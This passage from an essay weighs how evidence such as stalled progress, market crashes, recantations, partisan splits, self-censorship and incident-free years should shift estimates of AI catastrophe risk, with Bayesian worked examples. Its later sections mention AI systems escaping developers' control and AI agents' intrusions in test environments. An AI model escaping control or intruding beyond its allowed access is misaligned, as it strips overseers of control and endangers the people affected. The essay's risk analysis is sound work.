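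Researchers would be right to wait before concluding that AI progress had stalled. In May 2024 there was a reasonable case that it had slowed, and within months that case looked wrong. Suppose every year of a real stall is disappointing, but so is one year in four during a long boom. For a researcher who starts with a 10 percent chance that a stall has begun, one disappointing year raises that chance to 31 percent, and a second raises it to 64 percent. Two such years would be a good reason to expect advanced AI later, but much weaker evidence about whether people could control it once it came.

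**A crash in AI share prices** could reduce concern about AI catastrophe even if the models kept improving. Competition could, for instance, force AI companies to cut their prices, and their profits could then disappoint investors. The dot-com crash of 2000 ruined many internet companies, but people went on using the internet more every year. After a crash, a minister dealing with failing lenders and rising unemployment would have little time for AI catastrophe. The companies would also have a new argument against costly safety rules, so policy could weaken soon afterwards.

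A crash could also make catastrophe less likely for a while, because training the largest models is very expensive. But companies short of money might cut their safety teams before they cut research, and a government anxious to revive the industry might let them. A researcher who lowered her estimate because the money had run out would need to watch for safety cuts and government leniency.

Concern could fall if Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had been wrong about the danger. The news would be widely reported, and people who had relied on his judgement would have reason to reconsider. Those who never had a firm view would be the most likely to change what they say. Anyone else should first ask what changed his mind. A recantation without an argument should count as roughly one person's opinion, and less if that person had just joined an AI company.

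One recantation among hundreds of signatories is weak evidence. If each of 300 signatories had a 1 percent chance every year of withdrawing for purely personal reasons, there would be a 95 percent chance of at least one withdrawal a year, and newspapers would report the most famous. Hardly any signatories have recanted in three and a half years, though that rate would have produced about ten withdrawals.

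**A partisan split** could shift concern regardless of what AI had done. Where the party that dismisses the danger is in power, policy would probably change before public opinion, because leaders can reverse a policy in a day while their voters take years to follow. Concern would then fall among that party's voters, as Republican worry about the climate did, and perhaps rise among the other party's.

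Merkley and Stecula's result is awkward for campaigners because Democratic politicians who made AI catastrophe one of their main causes might alarm their own voters and put off Republicans, even if everything they said was accurate. Average national concern could then hold steady or rise while the majority needed for a lasting law disappeared. Bipartisan bills such as the AI Kill Switch Act reduce this risk because neither party can easily treat them as the other's cause, but only while enough politicians in both parties are willing to sponsor them.

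People may voice less concern if they fear penalties, even informal ones. An employee may fear for a job, a company preparing to sell shares may want fewer frightening posts from its staff, and an official may worry about a quarrel with the US government. Kuran and Sunstein use the term "reputational insurance" for how people also tone down what they say in case an opinion becomes unpopular later, so people can start saying less before anyone has been punished.

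People inside the AI companies would probably go quiet first. They have the most to lose, and their observations are the hardest to replace. Outsiders could detect this by comparing named statements with anonymous surveys. If researchers' anonymous estimates of the risk stayed near 5 percent while fewer researchers spoke publicly, fear of the consequences would explain their silence better than reduced concern would. The comparison would become less useful after some years if Kuran and Sunstein are right that silence eventually changes beliefs.

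### Five quiet years

Years without incidents are the hardest trigger to judge, because quiet can be either weak or strong evidence depending on what is missing. Imagine two equally likely possibilities. In a safe world, AI never causes a catastrophe. In a dangerous world, there is a 2 percent chance of one every year. The chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe is 1 in the safe world and 0.98^5, or 0.9039, in the dangerous one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of being in the dangerous world after five such years is

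0.9039 / (0.9039 + 1) = 0.4748

Kuran and Sunstein note that companies facing environmental rules like to compare campaigners to the boy who cried wolf. People who warn of AI catastrophe would certainly hear the same after five quiet years. The comparison would be unfair if the catastrophe was the only thing they had warned of that hadn't happened, because a 2 percent yearly risk usually produces no catastrophe in five years. Someone who began by giving even odds to a 2 percent yearly risk and to no risk at all would still be about 47 percent confident that the risk was real.

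Now suppose that the dangerous world also has a 30 percent chance each year of a serious warning incident, such as an AI system escaping its developers' control and doing real damage, and that the safe world never has one. The chance of five years with no such incident in the dangerous world is 0.7^5, or 0.168, and the probability of being in that world becomes

0.168 / (0.168 + 1) = 0.144

This is a fall from 50 percent to about 14. Taking account of the missing catastrophe as well only lowers it to 13. It would take about 88 years without a catastrophe to provide as much reassurance as five years without a warning. (Some philosophers doubt that the absence of an extinction is evidence at all, since nobody could have observed one. That problem does not affect missing warnings, which people would survive to see.)

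Careless companies could have alarming accidents even in the safe world, which the example ignores. If the safe world has a 10 percent chance of an incident each year, five years without one lower the probability of danger to 22 percent instead of 14. An incident then triples the odds of danger rather than proving it. Someone who started at even odds and counted 2026 as a year with an incident would now put the probability at 75 percent. Each quiet year multiplies the odds by seven-ninths, so the probability would fall below 50 percent only after five quiet years, at the end of 2031.

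People disagree about whether the events of 2026 count as a serious warning. Cal Newport would probably blame the Hugging Face breach on carelessness. If he is right, the breach was nearly as likely to happen whether or not AI is dangerous, so it is only weak evidence of danger. Without an agreed standard, worried people will be tempted to count every mishap as a warning, and sceptics will be tempted to explain each one away. Both sides could avoid some later arguments by agreeing now on what a serious warning would look like.

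Quiet years are also less reassuring if incidents can stay secret. Anthropic, for instance, found its agents' intrusions only because it went looking after OpenAI's disclosure. If the public learns of only one serious incident in three, the yearly chance of a visible warning in the dangerous world falls from 30 percent to 10 percent. In the simple version of the example, five years of silence then lower the probability of danger to 37 percent instead of 14 percent. Narrow reporting rules and penalties for speaking would therefore lead to more years without a visible warning, but those years would be weaker evidence of safety.

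Anthropic has cut its internal tests off from the live internet, which should make this kind of incident rarer even if the underlying danger is unchanged. Five years with few incidents might therefore show only that such precautions work. In that case, a government that dropped them because incidents had been rare would make incidents more likely again.
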